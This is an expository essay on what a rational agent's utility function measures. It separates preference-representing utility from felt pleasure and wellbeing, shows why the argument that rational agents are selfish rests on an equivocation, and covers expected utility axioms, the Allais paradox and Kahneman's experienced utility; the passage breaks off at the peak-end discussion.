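# Utility, Pleasure and Self-Interest: What a Rational Agent's Utility Function Does and Does Not Measure

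## Two meanings of "utility" and the argument that joins them

In decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it wants and believes, a utility function assigns each outcome a number, called its utility, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Decision theorists hold that a rational agent maximises its expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability, so an option with an even chance of utility 10 or utility 2 has an expected utility of 6. In moral philosophy the word has an older sense. Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and other utilitarians tied utility to happiness, and nineteenth-century economists treated it as an amount of pleasure.

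People often run these senses together and conclude that decision theorists picture the rational agent as a pleasure-seeker, or as selfish. Set out in steps, the reasoning is:

1. A rational agent maximises its own utility.
2. An agent's utility is its own pleasure.
3. So a rational agent seeks only its own pleasure.

The conclusion would follow if "utility" had one meaning throughout.

### Where the argument fails

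Premise 1 comes from decision theory, where utility represents preferences. In *Morals by agreement*, the philosopher David Gauthier (1986) wrote that an agent chooses rationally when she maximises her utility "considered as a measure of her preferences". A preference is an agent's ranking of one outcome above another, whatever the outcomes concern. An outcome is a full description of how things turn out, including facts the agent may never learn. Suppose Maria has £5,000, which she can spend on a holiday or give to a clinic abroad for a stranger's operation, and she prefers that the stranger recover. The stranger's recovery is part of the outcome even if she never hears of it.

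Premise 2 concerns hedonic utility, the amount of pleasure minus pain that a subject feels. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, who returned to Bentham's usage, call it "experienced utility". Maria expects to enjoy the holiday more than the thought of the gift, so on a scale of pleasure the holiday might get 8 and the gift 3. But her utility function must rank the gift higher, say 1 to 0, because she prefers it. Giving the money away therefore maximises her utility, as premise 1 requires. Premise 2 is also true if "utility" there just means pleasure. Yet the conclusion is false of her, so the argument as it stands is invalid. It uses "utility" in two senses, a fallacy logicians call equivocation.

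Giving "utility" the same meaning in both premises makes the argument valid, but the argument then needs a substantive claim about motivation that the definition of utility does not supply. If "utility" means pleasure, premise 1 becomes the claim that rational agents maximise their expected pleasure. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a set of lecture notes on decision theory, calls this the MEP Principle and classes it as a form of psychological hedonism, the view that people want nothing for its own sake except their own pleasure and the avoidance of their own pain. If "utility" means a representation of preferences, premise 1 is unproblematic, but premise 2 becomes the claim that every agent ranks outcomes by the pleasure they bring to that agent.

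Two cases in the same notes show why the definition cannot supply it. A mother knowingly takes on hardship for her children, and a soldier chooses a painful death to save her comrades. We can imagine both women without contradiction and assign utilities to what they want, so "utility" in decision theory does not mean pleasure. This holds even if psychological hedonists are right that real people never do such things knowingly, and that anyone who seems to must wrongly expect to come out better off.

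The hedonist can concede that the two women are conceivable but call them irrational. By a selfish standard, their goals are irrational because they care about people they should not care about. Their beliefs may still be sound, and their choices may fit their goals exactly. If we defined utility as pleasure, we would have to accuse the soldier of failing to maximise expected utility. That is a mistake in choosing an action given one's beliefs and goals, and she has not made it. Even a convinced egoist therefore has a reason to define utility without reference to pleasure and to argue separately about which goals are rational.

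### How one word came to have both meanings

In plain English, utility means usefulness, and Bentham started from that meaning. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he defined utility as the property of an object by which it tends to produce "benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness" or to prevent their opposites, and he added that all of these come to the same thing. He also defined promoting a person's interest as adding to the sum of their pleasures or reducing the sum of their pains. In his first paragraph, he claimed that pleasure and pain determine both what people ought to do and what they will do. A reader who accepts all this has little reason to separate a theory of motivation from a theory of value.

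The happiness in question may be an individual's or a whole community's, but Bentham judged actions and laws by the community's, so he was not an egoist about right and wrong. His procedure treats pleasure as a quantity. For each person an action affects, he would value every pleasure and pain by its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time, include the further pleasures and pains likely to follow, and subtract the pains from the pleasures. He would then add up the results for everyone affected. He did not expect anyone to do this before every decision. In a note of 1822 he complained that the word "utility" does not point to pleasure and pain as clearly as "happiness" does, and that this had kept people from accepting his principle.

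William Stanley Jevons brought Bentham's definition of utility into economics in 1871 with *The theory of political economy*. He named pleasure and pain as the ultimate objects of the economist's calculus and wrote that "to maximise pleasure, is the problem of Economics". He quoted Bentham's definition with approval but added that the will or inclination of the person concerned is the sole test, for the time being, of what is useful. This condition is a step towards preference, because it makes what has utility for a person depend on what she is inclined to choose.

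The economist Ulrich Witt (2016), in *The transformations of utility theory*, finds two further changes in Jevons. Bentham had listed fourteen sorts of pleasure and twelve sorts of pain, and Jevons combined them into one feeling that a single variable, *u*, could represent. Jevons also held that every mind is inscrutable to every other, whereas Bentham had thought an observer could assign a number to someone else's pleasure.

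The philosopher and economist John Broome describes in *‘Utility’* (1999) how, after Jevons, economists also stopped using the word for a thing's tendency to produce good and began using it for the good produced. A person's utility had meant her usefulness in promoting good around her, and it came to mean her own good.

Francis Edgeworth took the idea of measurable pleasure further than most. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), he based his mathematics on estimates of quantity of pleasure and treated principles of greatest happiness, "Utilitarian or Egoistic", as the first principles of ethics and economics. He represented individuals by functions that included their capacity for pleasure. He wanted to distribute means according to that capacity, and he accepted that the shares would be unequal. Since he also assumed that economic agents act only from self-interest, the three-step argument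 would have come close to restating his starting assumptions.

Economists then stopped using "utility" to mean pleasure, but kept the word. John Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, calls the older approach "happiness theory" and the newer one "preference theory", and he dates the change from Vilfredo Pareto and above all from John Hicks's work of 1939. Preference theorists explain behaviour by what people prefer and treat the utility function as a convenient mathematical summary. Harsanyi remarks that one could restate modern economics without mentioning utility, though this would be somewhat inconvenient. He says economists made the change because they wanted to be rid of an outdated hedonistic psychology and because they thought that choices, unlike feelings, can be publicly observed. He partly doubts the second reason, because people's choices do not always show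 their real preferences.

In 1934, Hicks and R. G. D. Allen derived from the theory what should be observable in market demand. Paul Samuelson went further in 1938 and tried to build the theory of demand from prices, quantities, incomes and a postulate of consistent choice. According to Witt, today's textbooks start from axioms about preferences and deduce a utility function from them. These axioms include completeness, which means that the agent can compare any two options, and transitivity, which means that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

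Economists now define utility so that one thing has greater utility for a person than another if and only if she prefers it. As Broome points out in *Lessons from economics*, a person's preferences therefore maximise her utility by definition. In this sense of utility, Premise 1 constrains the form of an agent's preferences but not their content. Witt regards this development as a loss. He complains that nobody seems to know what psychic experience the index number stands for, and he would like to restore some of Bentham's psychology. One may share his wish for a richer account of motivation, but it would have to come from evidence about motivation, since, as Witt himself says, economists have removed feeling from the index.

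### A person's good as a third meaning

A similar reading, on which "utility" means wellbeing, has outlasted the pleasure reading. Wellbeing is how well a life goes for the person who lives it, whatever that consists in. If the holiday would have cured Maria's exhaustion, making the gift may reduce her wellbeing even though she prefers to make it. Broome complains that economists use "utility" both for wellbeing and for the representation of preferences. When they judge policies, they often write the value of a state of affairs as a function of everyone's utilities, W(u₁, u₂, … uₙ), which in the utilitarian version is their sum. Each *u* in that sum has to be a person's good, or the formula would not express utilitarianism. When the same economists explain what a shopper buys, *u* represents her preferences.

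The double use allows a second version of the three-step argument. If "good" replaces "pleasure" in premise 2, the conclusion is that a rational agent seeks only its own good. This version appeals to people who would never call themselves hedonists, but it relies on the same equivocation.

Economists tend to connect the two meanings by assuming that a person prefers one thing to another if and only if it is better for her. Broome (1999), in *Ethics out of Economics*, rejects this assumption with an example from his own life. He brushed his teeth thoroughly, and so preferred thorough brushing to a quick brush, because he thought it was good for them. Then his dentist hinted that it was wearing them out. If the dentist is right, Broome preferred what was worse for him.

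Broome thinks the confusion does more harm when choices involve risk. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms can be treated as maximising expected utility. If the utility in their theorem measured wellbeing, a sure gain of one unit of wellbeing would be exactly as good for a person as an even chance of two units or none. That is not obvious, and many people would take the sure unit, as the theory allows. If a person's utility is the square root of her wellbeing, for example, the sure unit has a utility of 1 and the gamble has an expected utility of about 0.71. She therefore prefers the sure unit, although both options have the same expected wellbeing. Her choice maximises expected utility, but her utility is a different quantity from her wellbeing.

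Kenneth Arrow saw this in 1951. He observed that one could replace the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale with its square and describe the same behaviour as maximising the expected value of the square root. The original scale is more convenient, but in Arrow's view it has nothing to do with welfare. Harsanyi disagreed in 1975, arguing that a utility function, "as its name shows", indicates how much subjective importance a person gives to her goals. Broome answers that the name is no evidence of this, because "utility" is a technical term with a stipulated meaning. He grants that a better defence of Harsanyi's position can be built on Harsanyi's own results. That argument could show at most that two different quantities agree.

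Broome's remedy is to stop using "utility" for a person's good, since "good" and "wellbeing" already have that meaning. He first made the complaint in a 1991 article, *Utility*. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen responded on terminology in an article also titled *Utility* (1991), and Broome answered in *A Reply to Sen* (1991). In his other writings Sen gives more standing to the utilitarians' own usage. In *Development as Freedom* (1999) he notes that utility was pleasure, happiness or satisfaction for Bentham, and that modern utilitarians often mean the fulfilment of desire or a representation of choice. This is an accurate report of usage, and utilitarians are free to use the word as they do. But the three-step argument fails because it switches between meanings, any of which is harmless if a writer keeps to it from the first premise to the last.

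### Premises that could repair the argument

An invalid argument can still have a true conclusion, so someone who believes that rational agents serve only themselves can look for a further premise that would make the argument valid. Stating the candidate premises requires a few more terms. A final goal is something wanted for its own sake, as when Maria wants the stranger to recover and wants nothing further from it. An instrumental goal is something wanted because it helps to bring about something else, as when Maria works overtime to raise the money. Self-interest is the pursuit of one's own wellbeing as the only final goal. A donor would act from self-interest if he gave to the clinic solely to win a promotion, and wanted the promotion solely for the better life it would bring him.

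Four premises have had serious defenders or a lasting appeal:

- All desire is, at bottom, desire for one's own pleasure. If this is true, Maria is mistaken about her own motives, and any function that represents her preferences also ranks outcomes by the pleasure she expects from them.
- Reason demands self-interest. Maria may then want what she says she wants, but she is irrational to act on it. To reach a conclusion about pleasure, one would have to add that wellbeing consists in pleasure.
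- An agent's goals are its own, so in pursuing them it acts for itself. Maria's wish for the stranger's recovery is, after all, Maria's wish.
- Getting what one wants is good for oneself. Maria would then gain in wellbeing from the stranger's recovery simply because she wanted it, whether or not she ever heard of it.

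## Utility as a representation of preferences

Maria's utility function assigned 1 to the gift and 0 to the holiday, but any two numbers would have represented her preference as long as the gift's was larger, because a ranking determines only their order. Expected utility is an average, so to calculate it a decision theorist also needs to know how far apart the numbers are. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived these distances from the agent's preferences between gambles, without needing to measure the agent's pleasure.

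Suppose Maria has paid for the stranger's operation, and it can end in three ways:

- A: the stranger lives, but Maria believes that he died.
- B: the stranger dies, but Maria believes that he lives.
- C: the stranger dies, and Maria knows it.

She prefers A to B because she cares more about his life than about her own peace of mind. She prefers B to C because if he must die, she would rather not know. Her pleasure depends on what she believes, so it is −5 in A, +5 in B and −5 in C. She could choose between these outcomes if she decided in advance which treatment he gets and which letter the clinic will send her, and then forgot having decided.

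### The axioms and the theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns lotteries. A lottery gives each of several outcomes a probability, and the probabilities sum to 1. A sure outcome counts as a lottery in which that outcome has probability 1. The expression pL + (1 − p)M stands for a lottery that yields L with probability p and M otherwise, where L and M may themselves be lotteries. L ≽ M means that the agent prefers L to M or is indifferent between them, and L ~ M means that she is indifferent. There are four axioms:

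1. Completeness: for any lotteries L and M, L ≽ M or M ≽ L. The agent can compare any two lotteries, even if she only finds them equal.
2. Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N. Her preferences do not run in a circle.
3. Continuity: if L ≽ M ≽ N, there is a probability p such that pL + (1 − p)N ~ M. Some mixture of the best and the worst of the three is exactly as attractive to her as the one in between.
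4. Independence: for any lottery N and any probability p above 0, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N. Mixing the same third lottery into both, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged.

Maria would break continuity if she refused to exchange B for any lottery between A and C, however small the chance of C. Now suppose she gets C if a coin lands tails, and can choose only whether she gets A or B if it lands heads. Because she prefers A to B and the chance of C is the same either way, independence requires her to choose A.

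According to the theorem, if an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms, there is a function u that assigns a number to every outcome in such a way that

L ≽ M if and only if EU(L) ≥ EU(M),

where EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ) for a lottery that gives the outcomes x₁ to xₙ the probabilities p₁ to pₙ. The converse also holds: anyone who ranks lotteries by the expected value of some function satisfies all four axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not claim that the agent calculates u or wants more of it. They remarked that they had practically defined utility as the thing whose mathematical expectation one may legitimately take.

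The axioms relate an agent's preferences to one another. None of them mentions what the outcomes contain, whom they affect or how they feel.

### Finding the numbers

To find Maria's utilities, set u(A) = 1 for the best outcome and u(C) = 0 for the worst. This only chooses a scale, as Celsius did with the freezing and boiling points of water. Then offer her B for certain against a lottery between A and C, and vary the chance of A. If A has a 90% chance, she takes the lottery. If A has a 10% chance, she takes B. Continuity guarantees that she is indifferent at some point in between, and for Maria that point is 30%. So

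B ~ 0.3A + 0.7C, and therefore u(B) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3.

Stefánsson and Bradley (2017), in *What Is Risk Aversion?*, describe this as finding how far up the scale the middle outcome lies, with the worst outcome at the bottom and the best at the top. If Maria had demanded a three-quarters chance of A before giving up B, B would lie three quarters of the way up.

These three numbers determine how she ranks every lottery over A, B and C. Take an even chance of B or C. She is indifferent between B and a 30% chance of A with C otherwise, so by independence we can replace B with that lottery without making the whole better or worse for her. The result is a 15% chance of A and an 85% chance of C. Any lottery over the three outcomes reduces in this way to some chance of A with C otherwise, and that chance equals the lottery's expected utility (here 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15). Since she prefers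 A to C, she prefers a greater chance of A to a smaller one, and so she ranks the lotteries by their expected utility.

She now has a choice between B for certain and an even chance of A or C. The lottery's expected utility is 0.5 and B's is 0.3, so she takes the lottery. Yet the lottery is sure to make her miserable, because in both A and C she believes the stranger is dead. She gives up a certain +5 for a certain −5 without breaking any axiom.

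Rescaling Maria's pleasure would not turn it into her utility either. A and C feel exactly the same to her, so every function of her pleasure assigns them the same number, but her utility function must assign A a higher one. A hedonist might suspect that she takes the lottery for the satisfaction of having given the stranger a chance, and that the figures omit this satisfaction. That may be true of some donors, but it is a conjecture about motives and needs evidence from outside the axioms.

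### What the numbers mean

Someone who disliked the scale from 0 to 1 could pick other numbers for the best and worst outcomes, say u'(A) = a + b and u'(C) = b, with a above 0 because Maria prefers A. Her indifference then leaves no freedom about B:

u'(B) = 0.3(a + b) + 0.7b = 0.3a + b.

For all three outcomes, u' = au + b. The same reasoning covers any number of outcomes, so any two utility functions that represent her preferences by their expected values are related in this way. Conversely, every function of the form au + b with a > 0 represents her preferences as well as u does, because multiplying all expected utilities by the same positive number and adding a constant preserves their order. A negative a would reverse her ranking. The table compares a permissible change of scale with an impermissible one.

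| Outcome | Pleasure | u | 10u + 20 | u² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: he lives, she believes he died | −5 | 1 | 30 | 1 |
| B: he dies, she believes he lives | +5 | 0.3 | 23 | 0.09 |
| C: he dies, she knows it | −5 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The functions u and 10u + 20 rank all lotteries in the same order. Squaring u keeps the outcomes in the right order, but if Maria maximised the expected value of the squares, she would exchange B for any chance of A above 9%, when in fact she demands 30%.

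Ratios between utility differences are the same on every permissible scale, but the zero and the unit are conventions. The step from B to A is seven thirds of the step from C to B, whether we compare 0.7 with 0.3 or 7 with 3. Setting u(C) = 0 does not mean that Maria does not care about the stranger's death. Likewise, assigning 1 to A and 0.3 to B does not mean that she wants A more than three times as much as B, since the figures on the other scale are 30 and 23. The zero on a scale of pleasure is not a convention, because it marks the boundary between pleasure and pain.

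Dietrich and List (2016) point out in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* that most economists would regard it as meaningless to ask whether an agent's utility in one situation is twice as large as in another. The lack of a fixed zero and unit would be a problem only for someone who wanted these utilities to measure satisfaction or wellbeing, for example to compare one person's with another's.

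### Why a selfish agent's utility need not measure its good

Maria cares about someone else, so her utilities are bound to differ from her own good. Tom, by contrast, cares only about how well his own life goes. He faces an operation that may bring full recovery, partial recovery or none. His utilities rank these outcomes by his wellbeing, because he always prefers what is better for him. Suppose he is indifferent between partial recovery for certain and a 70% chance of full recovery with a 30% chance of none. If full recovery has a utility of 1 and no recovery has a utility of 0, partial recovery has a utility of 0.7.

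Partial recovery may bring him 70% of the wellbeing that full recovery would add, in which case he is neutral about risks to his wellbeing. Or it may bring only half of that wellbeing, and he may prefer it to an even chance of full recovery because he dislikes such risks. His preferences, and therefore his utility function, are the same in both cases, so we can't infer from them how much wellbeing partial recovery brings him.

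Stefánsson and Bradley take a similar case from the philosopher Bengt Hansson. A professional gambler owns one copy of a book he is fond of and refuses to exchange it for an even chance of three copies or none. A decision analyst concludes that he is risk-averse. The gambler replies that he no longer minds risk because of his profession, and that he refuses because a second and third copy would have almost no value to him. Stefánsson and Bradley conclude that disliking risk and valuing further copies less are different states of mind, even if they lead to the same preference.

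Broome uses the name "Bernoulli's hypothesis" for the assumption that utility measures a person's good, so that u = aw + b, where u is her utility, w is her wellbeing and a is positive. Daniel Bernoulli seems to have made this assumption in 1738, in his paper on the St Petersburg paradox, which concerns a gamble with an infinite expected payout for which few people would pay much. Bernoulli showed that $100 for certain may be better than an even chance of $200 or nothing. Broome notes that he did not take the short further step of allowing that a certain amount of wellbeing may also be better than a gamble with the same expected wellbeing. The word "utility" did not mislead him, because he wrote in Latin and used *emolumentum*, which means something like "benefit" and was translated as "utility" in 1954. According to Broome, economists distrusted expected utility theory by the early 1940s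 because this hypothesis was so unattractive. Von Neumann and Morgenstern revived the theory, but their work does not support the hypothesis, although they did not make this clear.

Maria's example confirms Kenneth Arrow's remark about squaring the scale. If we square her utilities to get 1, 0.09 and 0, we can correctly describe her as maximising the expected value of the square roots of these numbers, but not of the numbers themselves. Writing about social policy, Arrow warned that if economists treated utilities like Maria's as welfare, people's tastes for gambling would help to determine how society should distribute income, even where the choice between policies involves no risk.

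John Harsanyi held that von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities show how much a person's goals matter to her, and he denied that their main purpose is to express her attitude to risk. Elsewhere he discussed how to compare the utility he would get from a new car with the utility a friend would get from a sailboat. He would ask what he himself would get from the boat if he had taken up sailing and had his friend's skill. Broome observes that Harsanyi is evidently asking about benefit, and replies that von Neumann and Morgenstern defined utility to represent preferences about risk.

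The better defence that Broome constructs for Harsanyi starts from an account of what makes one difference in wellbeing greater than another. Plausibly, the greater difference is the one that counts for more when we weigh the two against each other. Tom prefers partial recovery for certain to an even chance of full recovery or none. Compared with partial recovery, the gamble offers equal chances of a gain and a loss, so if he rejects it, the loss counts for more than the gain. If the loss is therefore the greater difference in wellbeing, partial recovery is more than halfway up his scale of wellbeing, which matches the utility of 0.7 he assigns it. With enough such gambles, one could match every difference in utility to a difference in wellbeing.

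Broome calls this argument weak, because Tom might reject the gamble simply because risk to his wellbeing is bad in itself. But he thinks a theorem that Harsanyi proved in 1955 makes it much stronger. The theorem, in Broome's version, rests on three premises:

- What is better for each person, among uncertain prospects, satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
- What is better overall satisfies them too.
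- A prospect is better overall if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone, and two prospects are equally good overall if they are equally good for each person.

It follows that the overall value of a prospect can be written as a sum of utilities, one for each person. The utilities that determine how Tom's possible gains weigh against his possible losses therefore also determine how his gains weigh against other people's losses, even when there is no risk. This makes it more credible that they measure amounts of wellbeing. Prioritarians, who think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, can still reject this step, but they then need another account of what a quantity of wellbeing is.

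Even if the repaired argument succeeds, it does not support interpreting utility as self-interest. Its utility functions represent what is better for each person, and they also represent her preferences only if she always prefers what is better for her. Maria, unlike Tom, does not always do so, yet her preferences still have a utility function.

### Choices or strength of desire

When we say that B has a utility of 0.3 for Maria, we may be summarising what she would choose or describing something in her mind. Economists have mostly favoured the first, behavioural reading. On this reading, preferring one outcome to another means choosing it, or being disposed to choose it, when both are available, and the utility function summarises these choices. Philosophers have mostly favoured the mentalist reading, on which preferences and utilities are states of mind that explain choices.

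In *Preferences, Decision Theory, and Consequentialism*, Hausman (2012) takes preferences to be total comparative evaluations, meaning that an agent prefers one outcome to another if she judges it better after taking into account everything relevant. He rejects definitions of preference in terms of choice or expected advantage. *Mistakes about Preferences in the Social Sciences* (2011) defends a similar view and counts as a mistake the idea that an agent's preferences coincide with her judgements of expected benefit to herself.

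Dietrich and List defend mentalism by analogy with other sciences. An archaeologist's evidence consists of pots and ruins, but her theories are about how people lived. Similarly, an economist might use only choices as evidence and still have a theory about minds. Physicists accept that electrons exist, though nobody sees them directly, because their best theories require them. Dietrich and List argue that by the same standard economists should provisionally accept that preferences exist, since the best economic theories contain something that plays the role of preference. They add that choices often have more than one possible explanation. In an example from Amartya Sen, a dinner guest takes the medium apple when offered a large, a medium and a small one, but takes the small one when the large one is gone. He may care about politeness, or about what his host thinks of him, and a researcher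 who could only watch him choose might never find out which. There is still a fact about his motive, and his answers to questions or his conduct in other situations might reveal it.

Stefánsson and Bradley also object to the purely formal reading. We often want to say that someone chose an option *because* it had the highest expected utility for her, but if utility merely summarizes her choices, it cannot explain them. An adviser who bases a recommendation on a client's utilities must likewise assume that the client has them before she chooses.

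Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, replies that mentalists attribute too much to the agent. A person drinks coffee because she likes the taste, but a decision model has to describe the outcome in enough detail to include every circumstance that would change her choice, such as whether she is running late and whether there is enough left for her flatmate. She may never have formed an attitude to anything so specific. Her choice can still be intentional and sensible, and a behavioural model can fit it. Such models also fit some choices of rats and pigeons, whose psychology presumably differs from ours. In Thoma's view, the model can help us discover that someone likes coffee, and this simple liking explains what she does.

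Neither side has won general agreement. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, argues that the recent philosophical defences of the behavioural approach all fail. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* denies that there is a sharp line between the two positions, arguing that hypotheses about mental states defined by their role reduce to hypotheses about how an agent is disposed to respond to inputs. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, prefers the mentalist reading for describing how people choose but thinks the behavioural reading is indispensable for saying how they ought to choose. Thoma's argument is persuasive about hurried choices at breakfast but has less force for someone like Maria, who has thought about and compared three carefully described outcomes.

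On the behavioural reading, utility cannot be pleasure, because the record of Maria's choices contains no information about her feelings. A second donor who made all the same choices but felt nothing in any of the three outcomes would have the same utility function. On the mentalist reading, 0.3 describes how strongly Maria wants B relative to A and C, possibly combined with her attitude to risk. But the strength of a desire is different from the pleasure of fulfilling it. Maria most wants the stranger to live, yet she will get no pleasure from it if A comes about. Dietrich and List identify preferences by their role in motivating action and leave aside what it feels like to have them. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that being hungry may have more utility for someone than being dead, although she enjoys neither. The same notes count moral commitments and feelings of terror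 among the motives that a utility function has to combine. A mentalist could still believe that only pleasure ever moves us, but he would be adding a psychological hypothesis to his reading of decision theory.

### Whether a theory that allows any goal is empty

Some critics reply that if utility can represent a desire for anything, the claim that people maximise it has no content. This objection appears in *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, a chapter of a book on the conception of the self associated with David Hume. The argument is that without limits on what an agent may want for its own sake, we can explain any behaviour by supposing that the agent wanted whatever the behaviour achieved. Such limits would make some behaviour count as irrational, but the theory would then no longer apply to everyone.

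The objection is correct for a single act. If Maria burned the £5,000, we could assign a high utility to burnt money. But the axioms concern patterns of preference, and some patterns cannot be represented by any utility function. If Maria preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, then u(A) would have to be greater than itself.

A less obvious pattern comes from the economist Maurice Allais. In the version that Stefánsson and Bradley use, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and the prizes are as follows:

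| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L2 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L3 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| L4 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1 and also L3 to L4. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of the three prizes. Preferring L2 to L1 requires

u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1), or 0.11u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5).

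Preferring L3 to L4 requires

0.90u(0) + 0.10u(5) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0), or 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5) > 0.11u(1).

No numbers satisfy both inequalities. The preferences violate independence, which requires that tickets 12 to 100 make no difference to either choice, since they bring the same prize in L1 as in L2 and the same prize in L3 as in L4. Stefánsson and Bradley think that such preferences may well be reasonable, and they criticise the orthodox theory for ruling them out. Even if they are right, the theory is not empty, because it rules out some patterns of choice, and economists can look for those patterns in the choices of generous people as well as anyone else's.

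The critic can answer that a defender of the theory can always redescribe the outcomes. Perhaps winning nothing in L1, after passing up a certain million, is a worse outcome than winning nothing in L3, in which case the contradiction disappears. Decision theorists do redescribe outcomes in this way, and sometimes they are right to. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes Emily, who cannot decide between a red mug and a blue one and picks the red more or less at random. She then refuses £1 to swap it for the blue. Her choices are inconsistent if the outcomes are just mugs and money, but consistent if she also cares about not giving up what she already owns, as many people seem to. In *Decision Theory*, Richard Bradley (2014) gives a general reason for including such concerns: consequences are the features of the world that matter to the person deciding, and a description that leaves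 out relevant ones may lead her to a poor decision.

If options could be redescribed without limit, any pattern of choice could be made to count as consistent, and the critic would be right. So a new description needs support apart from the choice it is meant to make consistent. If Emily cares about keeping what she owns, she should also be reluctant to swap her pen or her umbrella, and she may say so when asked. Maria's circular preferences count as consistent only if some difference between A offered against B and A offered against C matters to her. The axioms do not supply this evidence. The critic is therefore right that the theorem by itself does not explain anyone's behaviour. To use it in an explanation, one must find out what the person cares about.

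None of this brings utility closer to self-interest. A theory that leaves final goals open allows Maria's concern for the stranger as well as Tom's concern for himself. Restricting those goals to the agent's own pleasure would make the theory less empty, but only by assuming what the egoist was supposed to prove. Evidence about what people care about could equally show that they care about strangers.

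## Utility as felt pleasure

Since Maria's choices do not reveal how she feels, hedonic utility needs its own definition and its own method of measurement.

In 1881 Edgeworth imagined a "psychophysical machine" that continually registers how much pleasure someone feels and draws it as a curve. The curve's height at any moment is the intensity of the pleasure, and horizontal distance is time, so the curve shows the first two items on Bentham's list, intensity and duration. The person's happiness between two moments is the area between the curve and the zero line. If the scale includes pain, the curve can dip below the line, and the area there counts as negative.

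Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, replaced this sketch with a formal theory. They distinguish four things that one might mean by the hedonic utility of an episode such as a holiday or an operation:

- Instant utility is the pleasure or pain of a single moment, as the person reports it at the time or as physiological signs indicate it.
- Remembered utility is the person's later judgement of how pleasant or unpleasant the whole episode was.
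- Predicted utility is what someone believes beforehand about how pleasant an episode will be.
- Total utility is the amount of pleasure the episode contained, calculated from its instant utilities.

Researchers can ask people how they feel, what they remember and what they expect. But nobody reports total utility, so theorists need a rule for calculating it and a justification for the rule.

All four differ from what Kahneman and his co-authors call decision utility, the weight an outcome has in someone's choices. They illustrate the difference with an example suggested by the economist Paul Romer. A patient with profound amnesia owns two toasters. One works normally, and the other shocks him when he takes out the toast. He gasps and pulls his hand away, but by the next morning he has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between the toasters. The two toasters therefore have the same decision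 utility for him, although using one of them hurts. An economist who knew only which toaster he used each day would have no reason to suspect that one causes him pain.

Economists had given two reasons for ignoring feelings: nobody can measure them, and nobody needs to, because rational people who want pleasure will choose what gives them most of it. The toasters cast doubt on the second reason. Kahneman and colleagues answer the first by pointing out that loudness and felt warmth are just as private as pain, yet psychologists have measured them for decades. As a sugar solution gets sweeter or a shock gets stronger, people's reports of pleasure or pain change in an orderly way that is similar from person to person. Pleasure also resembles temperature in having a neutral point. Someone who puts one hand in warm water and the other in slightly warmer water will eventually report that both feel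 neither hot nor cold. The neutral feeling stays the same even when different things produce it, which gives the scale a natural zero.

### From moments to a total

Suppose that we have a record of someone's instant utility throughout an episode. Kahneman and his co-authors call this record a utility profile and impose three conditions, or axioms, on how total utility depends on it:

1. Adding a neutral period to a profile leaves its total utility unchanged.
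2. Raising instant utility at any moment never lowers total utility.
3. If a profile consists of two parts, replacing one part with another of higher total utility raises the total utility of the whole.

Given a technical assumption of continuity, these axioms hold if and only if total utility ranks profiles by

∫ v(u(t)) dt,

where u(t) is the instant utility at time t, the integral runs from the beginning of the episode to its end, and v is a function that never decreases and assigns 0 to the neutral state.

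The proof divides the episode into many short intervals of equal length. By axiom 3, what happens in one interval does not affect the value of a given feeling in another, so the total can be written as a sum with one term per interval. By axiom 1, a minute of pleasure surrounded by neutral minutes is worth the same wherever it falls, so the same function v applies in every interval. As the intervals shrink, the sum approaches the integral.

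The function v is needed because the record may show only which moments are better than others. To use the reported levels directly, we must know that equal steps on the scale are equal differences in feeling. A fourth axiom captures this by requiring that the order of two profiles stay the same when both improve by the same number of points for the same length of time. If this axiom replaces the third, total utility ranks profiles by ∫ u(t) dt, which is Edgeworth's area.

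The difference matters for some comparisons. If a pain's badness is proportional to its reported level, sixty seconds at level 8 amount to 480 units and ninety seconds at level 6 amount to 540, so the shorter pain is less bad. If badness grows with the square of the reported level, the totals are 3,840 and 3,240, and the shorter pain is worse. But whatever v is, adding a painful period to an episode can never raise its total utility. Kahneman and his co-authors call this principle time monotonicity, and most of their experiments test whether people's memories and choices are consistent with it.

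The theory can allow for the fact that the moments of a day affect one another, because it adds up feelings. A strenuous walk is less attractive after a morning of tennis than after a morning at a computer, but the effect of the tennis is already included in how the walk feels. A more serious difficulty is that the order of the moments makes no difference to the total. Anyone who thinks a life that gets steadily better is preferable to one that gets steadily worse, even if both contain exactly the same moments, must reject one of the axioms.

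### Memory and the peak-end rule

If the sixty seconds of pain at level 8 are followed by thirty seconds at level 6, the total pain rises by 30 × 6 = 180 units. But a person might summarise the episode differently, for example by averaging the pain at its worst and last moments.

| Summary of the pain | 60 s at level 8 | The same, then 30 s at level 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Total (level × seconds) | 480 | 660 |
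| Average of worst and last moments | 8 | 7 |
| Average over all moments | 8 | 7.33 |

The longer episode contains more pain, but both of its averages are lower. If the final period lasted an hour instead of half a minute, the total would rise to 22,080, but the average of the worst and last moments would still be 7.

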